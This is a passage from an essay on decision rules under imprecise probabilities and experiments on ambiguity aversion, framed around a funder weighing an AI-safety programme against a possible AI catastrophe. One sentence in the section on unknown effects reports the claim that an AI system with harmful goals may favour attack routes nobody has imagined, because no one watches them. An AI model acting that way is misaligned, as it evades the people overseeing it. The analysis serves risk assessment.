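where *π* is the analyst's chance of thinking of the event, *λ* is its estimated frequency and *ξ* is its estimated average loss.

Carpenter and colleagues prove their results mathematically and do not test the procedure in a simulation or trial. They show that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and that its advantage shrinks if other analysts improve without it. The agency should continue as long as the next story is worth the work of writing and evaluating it.

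The proofs compare the unimaginative analyst's estimate with the procedure's own estimate, not with the true risk, so they more or less assume that speculation improves accuracy. The model allows for underwriters' errors only if they average out to zero. If the underwriters had made the imagined catastrophe seem three times as likely as it was, the true expected loss would be about 1.33 units a year. The analyst's estimate of 1.2 would then be much closer to the truth than the procedure's estimate of 2.

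Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should reduce this danger, because the underwriters can give a frightening story a very low frequency. This works only if the underwriters become sceptical enough as the stories become more extreme. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the underwriters share the writers' alarm, the procedure could prompt a needless ban that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided.

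The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate, but real attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new method. A very detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so the underwriters have to price a wider class of similar events. If the classes for two stories overlap, adding their expected losses counts some of the danger twice.

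The stories are also limited by what their writers find easy to imagine. One alternative is to search by category. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to the system. This should find combinations that no storyteller would think of, but the categories may be incomplete.

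### Do unknown effects cancel out?

Some possibilities will remain unimagined however hard people look. A funder who knows nothing about a programme's unimagined effects has no more reason to expect help than harm, and might ignore them because they add nothing to the expected difference between funding the programme and not funding it. People use this reasoning all the time. Someone who stops to give a stranger directions doesn't worry that the delay might lead to a car accident, because hurrying past could just as easily lead to one.

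Not knowing which way an effect will go is different from knowing that it averages zero. Treating the two alike applies the principle of indifference, and the answer again depends on how the possibilities are described. The programme's expected benefit, before its cost, is 5 units. If unknown effects are equally likely to add 2 units or subtract 2, the average stays at 5. It looks just as balanced to assume that they are equally likely to double the benefit or halve it, but then the average rises to (10 + 2.5)/2 = 6.25, and the decision changes.

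The effects people have thought of are also a biased sample of all possible effects. Researchers tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their colleagues are already discussing, and those who favour a programme may find its benefits more easily than its drawbacks. Nobody knows the overall direction of these biases. When a researcher discovers a new drawback, it could be a sign of many more or the last one left to find.

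Unknown effects most plausibly cancel out when they are remote side effects of ordinary actions, because the unknown effects of acting and not acting look alike. They much less plausibly cancel out in the probability of H, because an attacker needs only one route that the defenders have missed, and a capable attacker will look for it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that an AI system with harmful goals may prefer actions that people have not imagined, because nobody will be watching for them. Unknown defences lower the probability, as automated checking did, but defenders have to think of them and put them in place in time. So the unlisted possibilities probably raise the probability of H overall, although nobody can say by how much.

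A higher probability of H makes the safety programme a better purchase only if the programme protects against some of the routes that the extra danger comes from. In the earlier example, the programme's net gain ran from −0.8 to +1 depending on how it affected unlisted attacks, and assuming that unknown effects cancel would hide that range. Some writers go further and conclude that unawareness leaves altruists with no guidance about what would make the world better overall. The funder's question is easier because only the effects on losses from H matter, and engineers can at least design defences that don't depend on knowing the route, such as backups and the ability to disconnect a system quickly.

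## How can a choice be made from a set of probabilities?

Even a defence that works against unforeseen attacks has to be worth its price, and a credal set may not be enough to determine whether it is. The safety programme's expected net gain is +1 unit at the best guess for H, but it ranges from −3 to +11 across the set. A funder who keeps the whole set therefore needs a rule for choosing when some of its probabilities imply a gain and others a loss.

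### Rejecting only what every member rejects

The least demanding rule is maximality, which rules out an option only if a single alternative has higher expected value under every member of the credal set. Maximality rules out a rival programme that also halves the loss but costs 6 units, because it is 2 units worse than the original whatever the probability of H. It allows both paying for the original programme and refusing it, because the range includes probabilities on both sides of the break-even point of 0.08.

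Maximality forbids choosing an option that is worse than some available alternative on every view the chooser takes seriously. That is hard to object to, but maximality also permits too much. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that any single member of the set can prevent an option from being rejected. If the range ran from 0.02 to 0.081, maximality would still allow the funder to pay, even though the programme could gain at most 0.05 units and could lose 3.

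A rule that permitted only options that are best under every probability in the set would be no better. It would forbid both paying and refusing, and the funder has to do one or the other.

A defender of maximality can say that the funder should decide on other grounds, such as a promise to a partner or fairness to the people at risk. That is reasonable when such grounds exist, but it means the funder is no longer using the forecast to decide.

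### Best under some member

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set. Every E-admissible option also passes maximality. With only two options, as in the choice about the programme, the two rules usually permit the same options, but with three, maximality can permit an option that E-admissibility rules out.

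Suppose the probability of H could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone must choose one of the following:

- a bet that pays 1 unit if H occurs
- a bet that pays 1 unit if H does not occur
- a sure 0.4 units.

If *p* is the probability of H, the bets have expected values of *p* and 1 − *p*, so at least one of them is always worth 0.5 or more. The sure 0.4 is therefore never the best option, and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it, because neither bet beats it under every probability in the set. The bet on H is worth less than 0.4 when *p* is below 0.4, and the bet against H is worth less than 0.4 when *p* is above 0.6.

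There is a case for Levi's rule here, since the sure 0.4 doesn't have the highest expected value under any of the person's probabilities. But a cautious person may answer that they have no idea which bet is the good one, and that either could be worth nothing. The disagreement disappears if they may toss a fair coin to choose between the bets. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of H, so maximality then rules out the sure 0.4 as well.

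E-admissibility doesn't help the funder choose, because paying is best under some members of the set and refusing is best under others. Mogensen and Thorstad object to both E-admissibility and maximality because one arbitrary member can be enough to make a choice permissible, even if that choice is bad under most of the others.

### Going by the worst case

The maxmin rule always ranks the options, and it selects the one whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest. The largest expected loss is 30 units without the programme and 19 with it, so the funder pays for the programme.

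Counting total losses matters here because refusing the programme leaves the funder exposed to the whole loss from H. A funder who looked only at the programme's net gain would compare a worst case of −3 with a certain 0 for refusing, and would refuse, mistaking that for the safe option.

In 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald recommended a worst-case rule for problems where no prior probability exists or the experimenter does not know it. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, showed which preferences lead to such a rule. Their example was a person who prefers betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Such a person may have too little information to form a single probability for the second urn, and may judge each bet by its lowest expected value.

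Several of their axioms are familiar. Preferences must be complete and transitive, must not jump abruptly, and must favour an option whose result is at least as good in every state. Two further axioms do the distinctive work:

- Certainty-independence: if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome.
- Uncertainty aversion: if you are indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

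The standard independence axiom is stronger than the first of these because it applies to mixtures with any third option, including an uncertain one. Gilboa and Schmeidler relax it to leave room for hedging. For example, a bet on H and a bet against H could each be worth nothing, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 whether or not H is true. A person who cares about the worst case should be allowed to prefer the coin toss to either bet.

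Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they match the maxmin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. (A convex set contains every average of its members.) Unless the person is indifferent among all options, only one such set fits their preferences. The theorem shows that maxmin choices can be orderly, but it gives a funder who doesn't already share this aversion to uncertainty little reason to adopt the rule.

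The rule's main fault is that it ignores all but the worst member of the set for each option. Suppose the funder could instead buy a stronger programme that costs 15 units and prevents 90% of the loss.

| Probability of H | Expected loss with the original programme | Expected loss with the stronger programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 15.2 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 16 |
| 0.30 | 19 | 18 |

The maxmin rule selects the stronger programme because it saves 1 unit in the worst case. Yet the original is better for every probability below 0.275, often by a wide margin. If 0.30 is in the set mainly because one forecaster insisted on it, the stronger programme is a poor use of 11 extra units.

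### Comparing each option with the best alternative

Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler trace to Savage, avoids some of this pessimism. An option's regret under a given probability is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available option. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Refusing the original programme has a largest regret of 11 units, if *p* is 0.30, while paying for it has a largest regret of only 3, if *p* is 0.02, so the funder pays. If the stronger programme is also available, the funder still chooses the original, because its largest regret remains 3 and the stronger programme's is 13.2.

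The attraction is that the funder avoids a choice that would look foolish compared with the alternatives. The drawback is that this comparison depends on which alternatives are listed. Suppose the funder could also launch a new AI product early, without any safety programme. This would earn 12 units but double the loss if H occurs.

| Option | Expected loss if *p* = 0.02 | Expected loss if *p* = 0.30 | Largest regret without early launch | Largest regret with early launch |
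|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 2 | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| Programme | 5 | 19 | 3 | 13 |
| Early launch | −8 (a gain) | 48 | not on the list | 29 |

Early launch has by far the largest regret, so the funder won't choose it. But adding it to the list changes the funder's choice from paying for the programme to doing nothing, because if H is unlikely, the programme now compares badly with a launch that would have earned money.

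This breaks a condition, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, that adding a losing option should not turn another loser into the winner. The fault is serious in practice because whoever draws up the list could steer the funder by adding a proposal that nobody intends to accept. One could reply that new opportunities do change what there is to regret.

### Using more of the set

A funder who finds the worst case too gloomy could also consider the best case. This approach, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight *α* to the worst expected value and 1 − *α* to the best. The expected loss then counts as

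- 30*α* + 2(1 − *α*) = 2 + 28*α* without the programme
- 19*α* + 5(1 − *α*) = 5 + 14*α* with it.

The funder pays if *α* is greater than 3/14 (about 0.21), so even a fairly optimistic funder would buy the programme. When *α* is 1, the rule is the same as the maxmin rule.

The mixture still leaves out everything between the extremes. An example from an earlier version of *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) shows what this can miss. There are four possible states, and each of four probability functions gives 0.7 to a different state and 0.1 to each of the others. A steady option pays 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, depending on the state, and an uneven one pays 1, 1, 4 or 4.

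| Option | Expected value under the 1st function | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Uneven | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Both options have the same worst case and the same best case, so the maxmin rule and every Hurwicz mixture rank them equally. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would presumably prefer the steady option, because its value depends less on which function is right.

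The smooth ambiguity model gets this result by using every member. It gives each member *p* a weight *μ*(*p*), with the weights adding up to 1, and values an option at

*V* = Σ *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(EV*ₚ*),

where EV*ₚ* is the option's expected value under *p* and *φ* is an increasing function that expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If *φ* is a straight line, the person simply averages the members and behaves like a precise forecaster. If *φ* is concave, so that it rises less and less steeply, the person dislikes spread in the expected values.

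Suppose the funder gives 0.02 a weight of 6/7 and 0.30 a weight of 1/7, so the average probability is 0.06. A simple concave choice for *φ* is minus the square of the expected loss, which makes large expected losses count for more.

| Option | Expected loss if *p* = 0.02 | Expected loss if *p* = 0.30 | Weighted average loss | Weighted average of squared losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 2 | 30 | 6 | 132 |
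| Programme | 5 | 19 | 7 | 73 |

A funder who is neutral about ambiguity would refuse to pay for the programme, because 6 is less than 7, but one who squares the losses would pay, because 73 is less than 132. Like insurance, the programme costs slightly more on average but makes the expected loss depend much less on which probability is right.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the model from three assumptions. The first is that the person maximises expected utility when the odds are known. The second is that they also do so when betting on which probability function is right. The third is that they value any option as they would a bet on the right function that pays, under each function, the sure amount they would find as good as the option if that function were right. A concave *φ* then means that the person is more cautious when betting on which function is right than when betting on a lottery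 with known odds.

The smooth model separates what a person believes from how cautious they are. The set and its weights represent the beliefs, and *φ* represents the caution. In the maxmin theorem, a wide set could reflect poor information, a cautious temperament or both. As *φ* becomes more and more concave, the smooth model approaches the maxmin rule applied to the same set, so maxmin is the extreme case of unlimited aversion to ambiguity. In 2010 the economist Larry Epstein used thought experiments to challenge the model, including this separation. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies to Epstein and argues that the model handles these cases without difficulty.

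The smooth model has a more serious problem for a funder who adopted a credal set because the evidence did not support precise numbers. It requires precise weights, and the decision can depend on them. If the weight on 0.30 fell from 1/7 to 1/50, the average squared loss would be about 22 without the programme and 32 with it, so even the funder who squares losses would refuse it.

It is also unclear whether someone with such weights still has an imprecise belief. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an old objection from Savage. Suppose the weights are your credences about which probability the evidence supports. If you would adopt that probability once you knew it, your credence in H now should be the weighted average, which is 0.06 in the example. The smooth model then describes someone who has a precise credence but treats it with caution. That attitude is coherent, but it differs from having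 no precise credence.

It is also unclear what would settle a bet on the right probability of H. Klibanoff and colleagues suggest using observable stand-ins, such as which of several experts turns out to be best informed. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid such bets by deriving the model from preferences among ordinary options. But they study a special case in which the person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption suits an urn one can draw from repeatedly better than it suits H, which will either occur within ten years or not.

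### Aiming for good enough

Planners in climate and water policy often give up on finding the best option. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version used in Robust Decision Making, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed around 2000. In one early study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They simulated these options in 1,611 plausible futures and looked for a policy with low regret across them. The combination did better than the tax alone when it was at least moderately likely both that climate damage would be high and that the economy would depart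 from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

The rule, when applied to a credal set, selects the option whose expected value is satisfactory under the largest share of the set's members. Suppose the funder can tolerate an expected loss of up to 20 units. Refusing the programme is then acceptable for probabilities up to 0.20, and paying is acceptable across the whole range, so the funder pays. If the limit were 6 units, refusing would be acceptable up to 0.06 and paying only up to 0.04, so the funder would refuse. The choice changes at a limit of 8 units, the point where the two options have the same expected loss.

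Another rule is to choose the option that is best, rather than acceptable, under the largest share of the probabilities. The operations researcher Martin Starr proposed such a rule in the 1960s, but its choice can change when one option is split into several similar ones. If the funder measures shares by length, paying is best over 79% of the range, from 0.08 to 0.30, so the rule selects paying. If administrators divided the programme into four nearly identical versions, each best over a quarter of that stretch, each version would have just under 20%, and the rule would select refusing, which has 21%.

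Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to vote-splitting in an election where each person votes for one candidate. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, where people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar candidates don't take votes from one another. This advantage depends on a fixed standard of what is acceptable. The RAND researchers usually define acceptability by regret, which makes it depend on the list of options again. Mogensen and Thorstad also give another reason to prefer a fixed standard for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

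Counting shares of a set raises the problem of weights again. A funder using Starr's rule could measure the range by ratios instead, so that going from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as much as going from 0.15 to 0.30. The part below 0.08 would then make up 51% of the range, and refusing would win without any vote-splitting. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that such a measure need not be a probability, because someone with an indeterminate belief doesn't think that exactly one member of the set is correct. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that there is a correct one. Even if the reply works, the funder would still have to choose a measure.

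Robust satisficing avoids this difficulty in the funder's case. With a limit of 20, every probability that makes refusing acceptable also makes paying acceptable, so paying ranks higher on either measure. But the rule doesn't distinguish between acceptable results. The stronger programme, at 15 units, also keeps the expected loss below 20 across the whole range, so it ties with the original even though it is worse for most probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad allow the decision-maker to break such ties on other grounds, for instance by discarding any option that is worse in every case. That wouldn't break this tie, because the stronger programme is slightly better near 0.30.

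### Wider sets for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill's confidence approach changes the set of probabilities instead of the decision rule. A person has several credal sets, each inside the next. A narrow set reflects judgements they hold with little confidence, while a wider one keeps only the judgements they are surer of. The higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision requires, so the person should use a wider set. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports confidence in a similar way. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how it rates its confidence on five levels, separately from how likely it considers an outcome.

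Suppose the funder is fairly confident that the probability of H is between 0.09 and 0.12, and very confident that it is between 0.02 and 0.30. If a unit is worth £1,000, the programme costs £4,000, and the funder might reasonably use the narrow set. The expected net gain from paying then runs from 0.5 to 2 units, so paying is better at every probability in the set. If a unit is worth £1 billion, the funder might use the wide set. Paying is better at some probabilities in that set and worse at others, so the funder would again need a rule for choosing. The maxmin rule would still favour paying, while maximality would permit either choice.

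People often treat a rough estimate this way, acting on it when little depends on the result and asking for something firmer when a great deal does. The approach also explains how someone can have a best guess without relying on it for everything. However, it requires a ranking of judgements by confidence and a schedule linking each level of stakes to a set of probabilities, and the evidence about H may not be enough to specify either very precisely. Combined with maximality, the approach also gives the least guidance when the decision matters most.

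Even measuring the stakes takes judgement. A funder who measures them by the 4 units in the budget may use the narrow set and pay. One who measures them by the 100 units that H would destroy may use the wide set for the same decision, and maximality would then allow them to refuse.

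## What do Ellsberg's urn and later experiments show?

A funder who follows the maxmin rule, or the smooth ambiguity model with a concave *φ*, will pay extra to depend less on unknown probabilities. Many people choose this way when they bet on urns. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) made such choices famous, and researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on them. It is less clear whether people have, or should have, the same preference when they face large, unlikely losses.

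### Four bets on one urn

An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, each either blue or yellow. You don't know how many of the 60 are blue. Before drawing one marble at random, you choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D. Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise.

| Bet | Wins on | Winning marbles out of 90 | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
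| A | Red | 30 | $33 | $33 |
| B | Blue | 0 to 60 | $0 | $67 |
| C | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 | $100 |
| D | Blue or yellow | 60 | $67 | $67 |

People very often prefer A to B and D to C, but no probability function fits both choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be someone's probabilities for red, blue and yellow. If they maximise expected utility, preferring A to B means *r* > *b*. Preferring D to C means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first choice. Their attitude to risk can't explain this, because all four bets have the same prize. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since A and B pay the same amount on yellow, and so do C and D.

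A credal set with the maxmin rule fits both choices, because A and D each have the higher worst case in their pair. The set need not include every possible mixture. Someone who is sure that between 20 and 40 of the marbles are blue has a worst case of $22 for B and $56 for C, so they still choose A and D.

A Hurwicz mixture also leads to A and D if it gives the worst case more than half the weight. Maximality permits A and D, but also B and C. Minimax regret ranks the two bets in each pair equally, since either could fall short of the other by up to $33. The common choices are therefore evidence against a single probability function, but they don't favour the maxmin rule over other cautious rules.

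Ellsberg put such questions to colleagues and others, though not in a controlled experiment, and reported that responses varied. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to Savage's axioms, or said that they would. Others violated them, some cheerfully and some with regret. After thinking over the conflict, a number of people who had felt committed to the axioms, including Savage, decided to keep the choices that violated them.

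Many later experiments use Ellsberg's simpler choice between two urns, which Gilboa and Schmeidler took as their example. Most people would rather bet on the urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on the one with an unknown mixture.

### Judging a bet alone

How much people dislike unknown odds depends heavily on what they compare those odds with. *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (Fox and Tversky, 1995) includes a study of 141 Stanford undergraduates that used two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 50 red and 50 black chips and the other with an unknown mixture. The students said how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100. Those who priced both bags offered about $24 on average for the known one and $15 for the unknown one. Those who saw only one bag offered about $18, whichever bag it was.

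Fox and Tversky concluded that people dislike ambiguity when something reminds them how little they know, such as a bet with clearer odds or a better-informed person. Later work suggests that this aversion is weaker, but not always absent, when people judge an ambiguous bet without a comparison.

A foundation might therefore value a safety programme differently depending on what else is on the agenda. If the programme appears next to a vaccine project with good trial data, the unknown probability of H will stand out. The vaccine project is relevant if it is a better use of the same money, but it gives no information about H. A foundation that values the programme less because of the contrast is making a mistake, whichever decision rule it uses.

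### Unknown odds or complicated odds?

People might also avoid the unknown urn because they have trouble with odds that come in two stages. *Ellsberg Revisited* (Halevy, 2007) tested this with four urns of ten balls each. Participants bet on a colour in each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One group of 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and another of 38 could win 20.

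| Contents of the urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mixture | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn by lot from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

On average, people in the small-prize group asked 17% less for the unknown urn than for the first urn, and people in the large-prize group asked 20% less. But they also asked less for the third and fourth urns, whose odds are fully known. In the third urn, for example, the chance of red is the average of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which is 0.5.

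Halevy found that 22 of the 28 people who gave the first two urns the same price also gave that price to the third and fourth. Of the 114 who priced the first two urns differently, only one gave the same price to all three urns with known odds. That person was also the only participant whose prices fitted the standard version of the maxmin rule, which predicts a lower price for the unknown urn and equal prices for the rest.

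These results suggest that much apparent ambiguity aversion is a failure to combine probabilities, which would be a poor basis for a norm. However, Halevy's test required nearly everyone to name exactly equal prices, so a careless participant could easily fail both parts, which probably makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

Other experiments differ on how strongly aversion to ambiguity is linked to aversion to two-stage lotteries. *Is it All Connected* also reports a particularly strong link, but *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* reports a much weaker one. In the second paper, most participants who were neutral about ambiguity still failed to combine the two stages correctly. Almost a quarter of those who did combine them correctly were not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more mathematically skilled part of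 the sample. So confusion explains some of the pattern, but some people who can do the arithmetic still care whether the odds are known.

### How common is the aversion?

How much ambiguity aversion experiments find depends on the test. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016) cites a comparison in which an average of 66% of responses were averse to ambiguity across ten two-urn studies, but only 27% across seven single-urn studies. The single-urn test is stricter because a response counts as averse only if it includes two matching choices, A over B and D over C.

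Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion*, used packs of cards instead of urns and varied the share of red cards. The other cards were black or white in an unknown mixture. For each participant, they looked for two switching points:

- the share of red at which the person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black
- the share of red at which the person is indifferent between "black or white" and "red or white".

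Someone who treats black and white as equally likely has both switching points at 1/3. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will bet on red even when slightly less than a third of the cards are red, so their first point is below 1/3. Their second point is above 1/3, because they stay with "black or white", whose odds they know, even when red is a little more common. If someone uses the maxmin rule and believes that black cards make up between 40% and 60% of the non-red ones, for example, their switching points are 2/7 (about 0.29) and 3/8 (about 0.38).

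About a third of the observations were close to 1/3 on both measures, and treating black and white equally predicted the results better than any other theory. In the best-fitting model, participants departed from neutrality towards ambiguity aversion in 20% of the choices where they could, and towards ambiguity seeking in 10%. The maxmin rule did very badly when applied to every possible mixture. A person following it would bet on red however few red cards there were, because there might be no black ones.

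A less demanding test that used only one switching point would have given a different impression. In the third version of the experiment, 73% of observations looked ambiguity-averse at the first switching point, but only 48% did at the second.

In the later study, Voorhoeve and colleagues found that about 45% of choices fitted a weak definition of aversion, in which the first switching point is below the second. About 30% fitted the strong definition, which requires the two points to be on either side of 1/3. They also asked 400 people the same questions four times, with different colours, to measure how consistently they answered.

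| Attitude, as a share of choices | Most consistent people | Middle group | Least consistent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (weak definition) | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| Neutral | 63% | 45% | 34% |
| Seeking | 11% | 22% | 33% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some results fit two categories. People who sought ambiguity had often not made up their minds, whereas aversion to it was equally common among careful and careless participants. This is evidence that aversion is a real attitude for some people, though they are a minority under the stricter definition.

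In a 2013 study, Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin excluded participants who answered incoherently and found that only 10% of the rest were averse to ambiguity. But Soo Hong Chew and colleagues found aversion in 69% of people who understood the task well, compared with 48% of those who understood it poorly or paid little attention.

### Losses and small chances

Most of these experiments offered a moderate chance of winning money, whereas an AI catastrophe would be a loss that most forecasters think unlikely. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) varied both the likelihood of the outcome and whether it was a gain or a loss. Each of the more than 500 participants saw only one condition. Everyone started with €20 and chose between a bag with known odds and a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mixture of two colours (for a 0.5 chance) or ten colours (for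 a 0.1 chance).

Earlier research, including a review by Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen, had suggested a fourfold pattern:

| | Chance of 0.5 | Chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning €20 | Aversion | Seeking |
| Losing €20 | Seeking | Aversion |

Kocher and colleagues' *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018) found overall aversion only in the condition with a 0.5 chance of winning. In the other conditions, people on the whole were neutral or preferred the unknown bag. Most participants were roughly neutral in every condition, but the predicted pattern appeared among the rest, including aversion for unlikely losses.

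The 0.1 chance of losing €20 is the condition most like H, where the best guess of the probability is 0.10 and the loss is 100 units. In that condition, the evidence suggests that most people are neutral toward ambiguity and some of the others are averse to it. This gives little support to the common assumption that the public would want extra spending on AI safety simply because the probability of catastrophe is unknown.

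The attitude could change the funder's decision. The experimenters measured its strength by finding the known probability that a participant considered exactly as good or bad as the unknown one. If a funder finds the unknown chance of H as bad as a known chance of 0.13, the safety programme is worth 50 × 0.13 − 4 = 2.5 units more than it costs. A funder who finds it only as bad as a known chance of 0.07 would value the programme at 0.5 units less than its cost and would refuse to fund it.

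Studies disagree about whether attitudes to ambiguity change when people face losses. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review found clear evidence that they do. But when Voorhoeve and colleagues gave participants 25 plastic coins worth £1 each and described the bets as chances to lose up to 20 of them, ambiguity aversion was about as common as when they described the bets as chances to win. They suggest that ambiguity seeking in other studies of losses may come partly from people who were unsure how to choose.

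The comparison with H is loose. Participants in these experiments could lose only money that the experimenters had just given them, and they knew how many colours the bag might contain. They did not have to consider the loss of other people's lives, or possible outcomes that had not been listed.

### People who make such decisions at work

Students betting small sums may be a poor guide to how officials and insurers behave. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) describes an experiment with both students and policymakers. Most participants combined two-stage odds correctly when the odds were known and simple. Their attitudes to ambiguity were more closely linked to their attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when the second stage was a matter of judgement than when it was a known lottery. The economists Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti later reported that policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference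 were generally averse to ambiguity, and that difficulty with two-stage odds did not fully explain this aversion.

These results make it harder to dismiss the aversion as a student's mistake. They don't show that the policymakers were right, or that they would choose the same way with a public budget as in a game.

Insurers face a problem closer to the funder's, because they have to price rare disasters. In 2011 Laure Cabantous and colleagues reported an experiment in which American insurers priced cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Sometimes the insurers received a precise probability, sometimes expert groups agreed on only a range, and sometimes each group gave a different precise number.

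The insurers charged more in both ambiguous cases than when they had a precise probability. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when the experts disagreed than when the experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they tended to charge less when the experts disagreed.

The flood and hurricane results are the relevant ones for H because H would be a catastrophe and its probability range came from people who disagree. They suggest that the way an adviser reports a forecast could affect how much people will pay for protection. People might pay less after hearing "experts put the probability between 0.02 and 0.30" than after hearing "one expert says 0.02 and another says 0.30", even though the same credal set could represent both reports.

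Insurers also have commercial reasons to be cautious. One hurricane produces many claims at once, and an insurer that set its premiums too low may go bankrupt. Insurers' prices therefore don't show how a government or a charity should treat ambiguity.

### Could the urn be rigged?

A person who turns down the unknown urn may simply distrust whoever filled it. Ellsberg recognised this and imagined a participant wondering how the experimenter might be trying to trick them. The psychologist Briony Pulford found significantly more aversion after pointing out to people that they might be deceived.

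Distrust can justify choosing both A and D only if the person thinks the organiser might change the urn's contents after seeing which bets are on offer. A fixed urn can't be rigged against both B and C. If the organiser has put in very few blue marbles, A is better than B, but the urn must then contain many yellow marbles, which makes C better than D. If the contents can change, the probability of blue is different in the two choices, so they no longer contradict each other.

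Experimenters have tried to remove the suspicion. Binmore and colleagues counted out the cards in front of participants and used a shuffling machine. They found little aversion, and think these precautions may be one reason. Kocher and colleagues asked participants to choose their winning colour before explaining the task, so nobody could have stocked the bag against them. They still found aversion for the 0.5 chance of winning, so distrust is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

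A funder should distinguish distrust from aversion to ambiguity, because they call for different responses. Suppose a laboratory says the probability of H is 0.05, and the funder suspects it is playing down the danger. That suspicion is evidence about H, and might reasonably raise the funder's own estimate to 0.10. If the funder then adds an allowance because the laboratory can't be trusted, they count the same worry twice. Aversion to ambiguity is whatever caution remains after the funder has adjusted the probabilities for distrust.

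### From what people choose to what they should choose

Savage offered the axioms as rules that people would want to follow once they understood them, so it counts against the axioms if informed people reject them after careful thought, as Ellsberg's colleagues did. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, using Ellsberg's problem and a similar one by the economist Maurice Allais. Violations of the principle persisted even after people read a clear explanation of it.

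More recent evidence gives less support to choices that violate the rules. In 2022 the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey, then let them reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many changed their choices to fit. However, the lotteries they chose between had known odds, so the result doesn't show that people would also give up their preference for known odds over unknown ones.

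People who persist in the preference are not merely making a slip, but they may still be mistaken. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who was himself tempted by Ellsberg's choices, thought that people might need more practice with the axioms. He also pointed out that tossing a coin can remove the ambiguity, as it did in the earlier choice between two opposite bets. Using the coin to choose between blue and yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the mixture, the same as betting on red. Someone who is allowed to toss the coin therefore has no good reason to pay extra for the bet on red. A funder cannot remove the ambiguity about H in this way, because nobody can sell them an equal and opposite exposure to a catastrophe.

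Some features of how people respond to ambiguity would make bad rules for decisions. A rule that recommended caution about unlikely losses and boldness about unlikely gains would give conflicting advice about the safety programme, because one person can describe the programme as avoiding a loss and another can describe it as a gain, since it saves what would otherwise be lost. Being cautious only when a clearer bet is available for comparison would also be a bad rule. Anyone who defends ambiguity aversion as rational therefore has to defend a more consistent version of it than most people display.

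The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein go further and argue against treating the choices as rational at all. The experiments can't settle that dispute. Defenders of the maxmin rule claim that a person with poor evidence may reasonably protect themselves against the worst of the probabilities the evidence allows, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how many people agree with Ellsberg.

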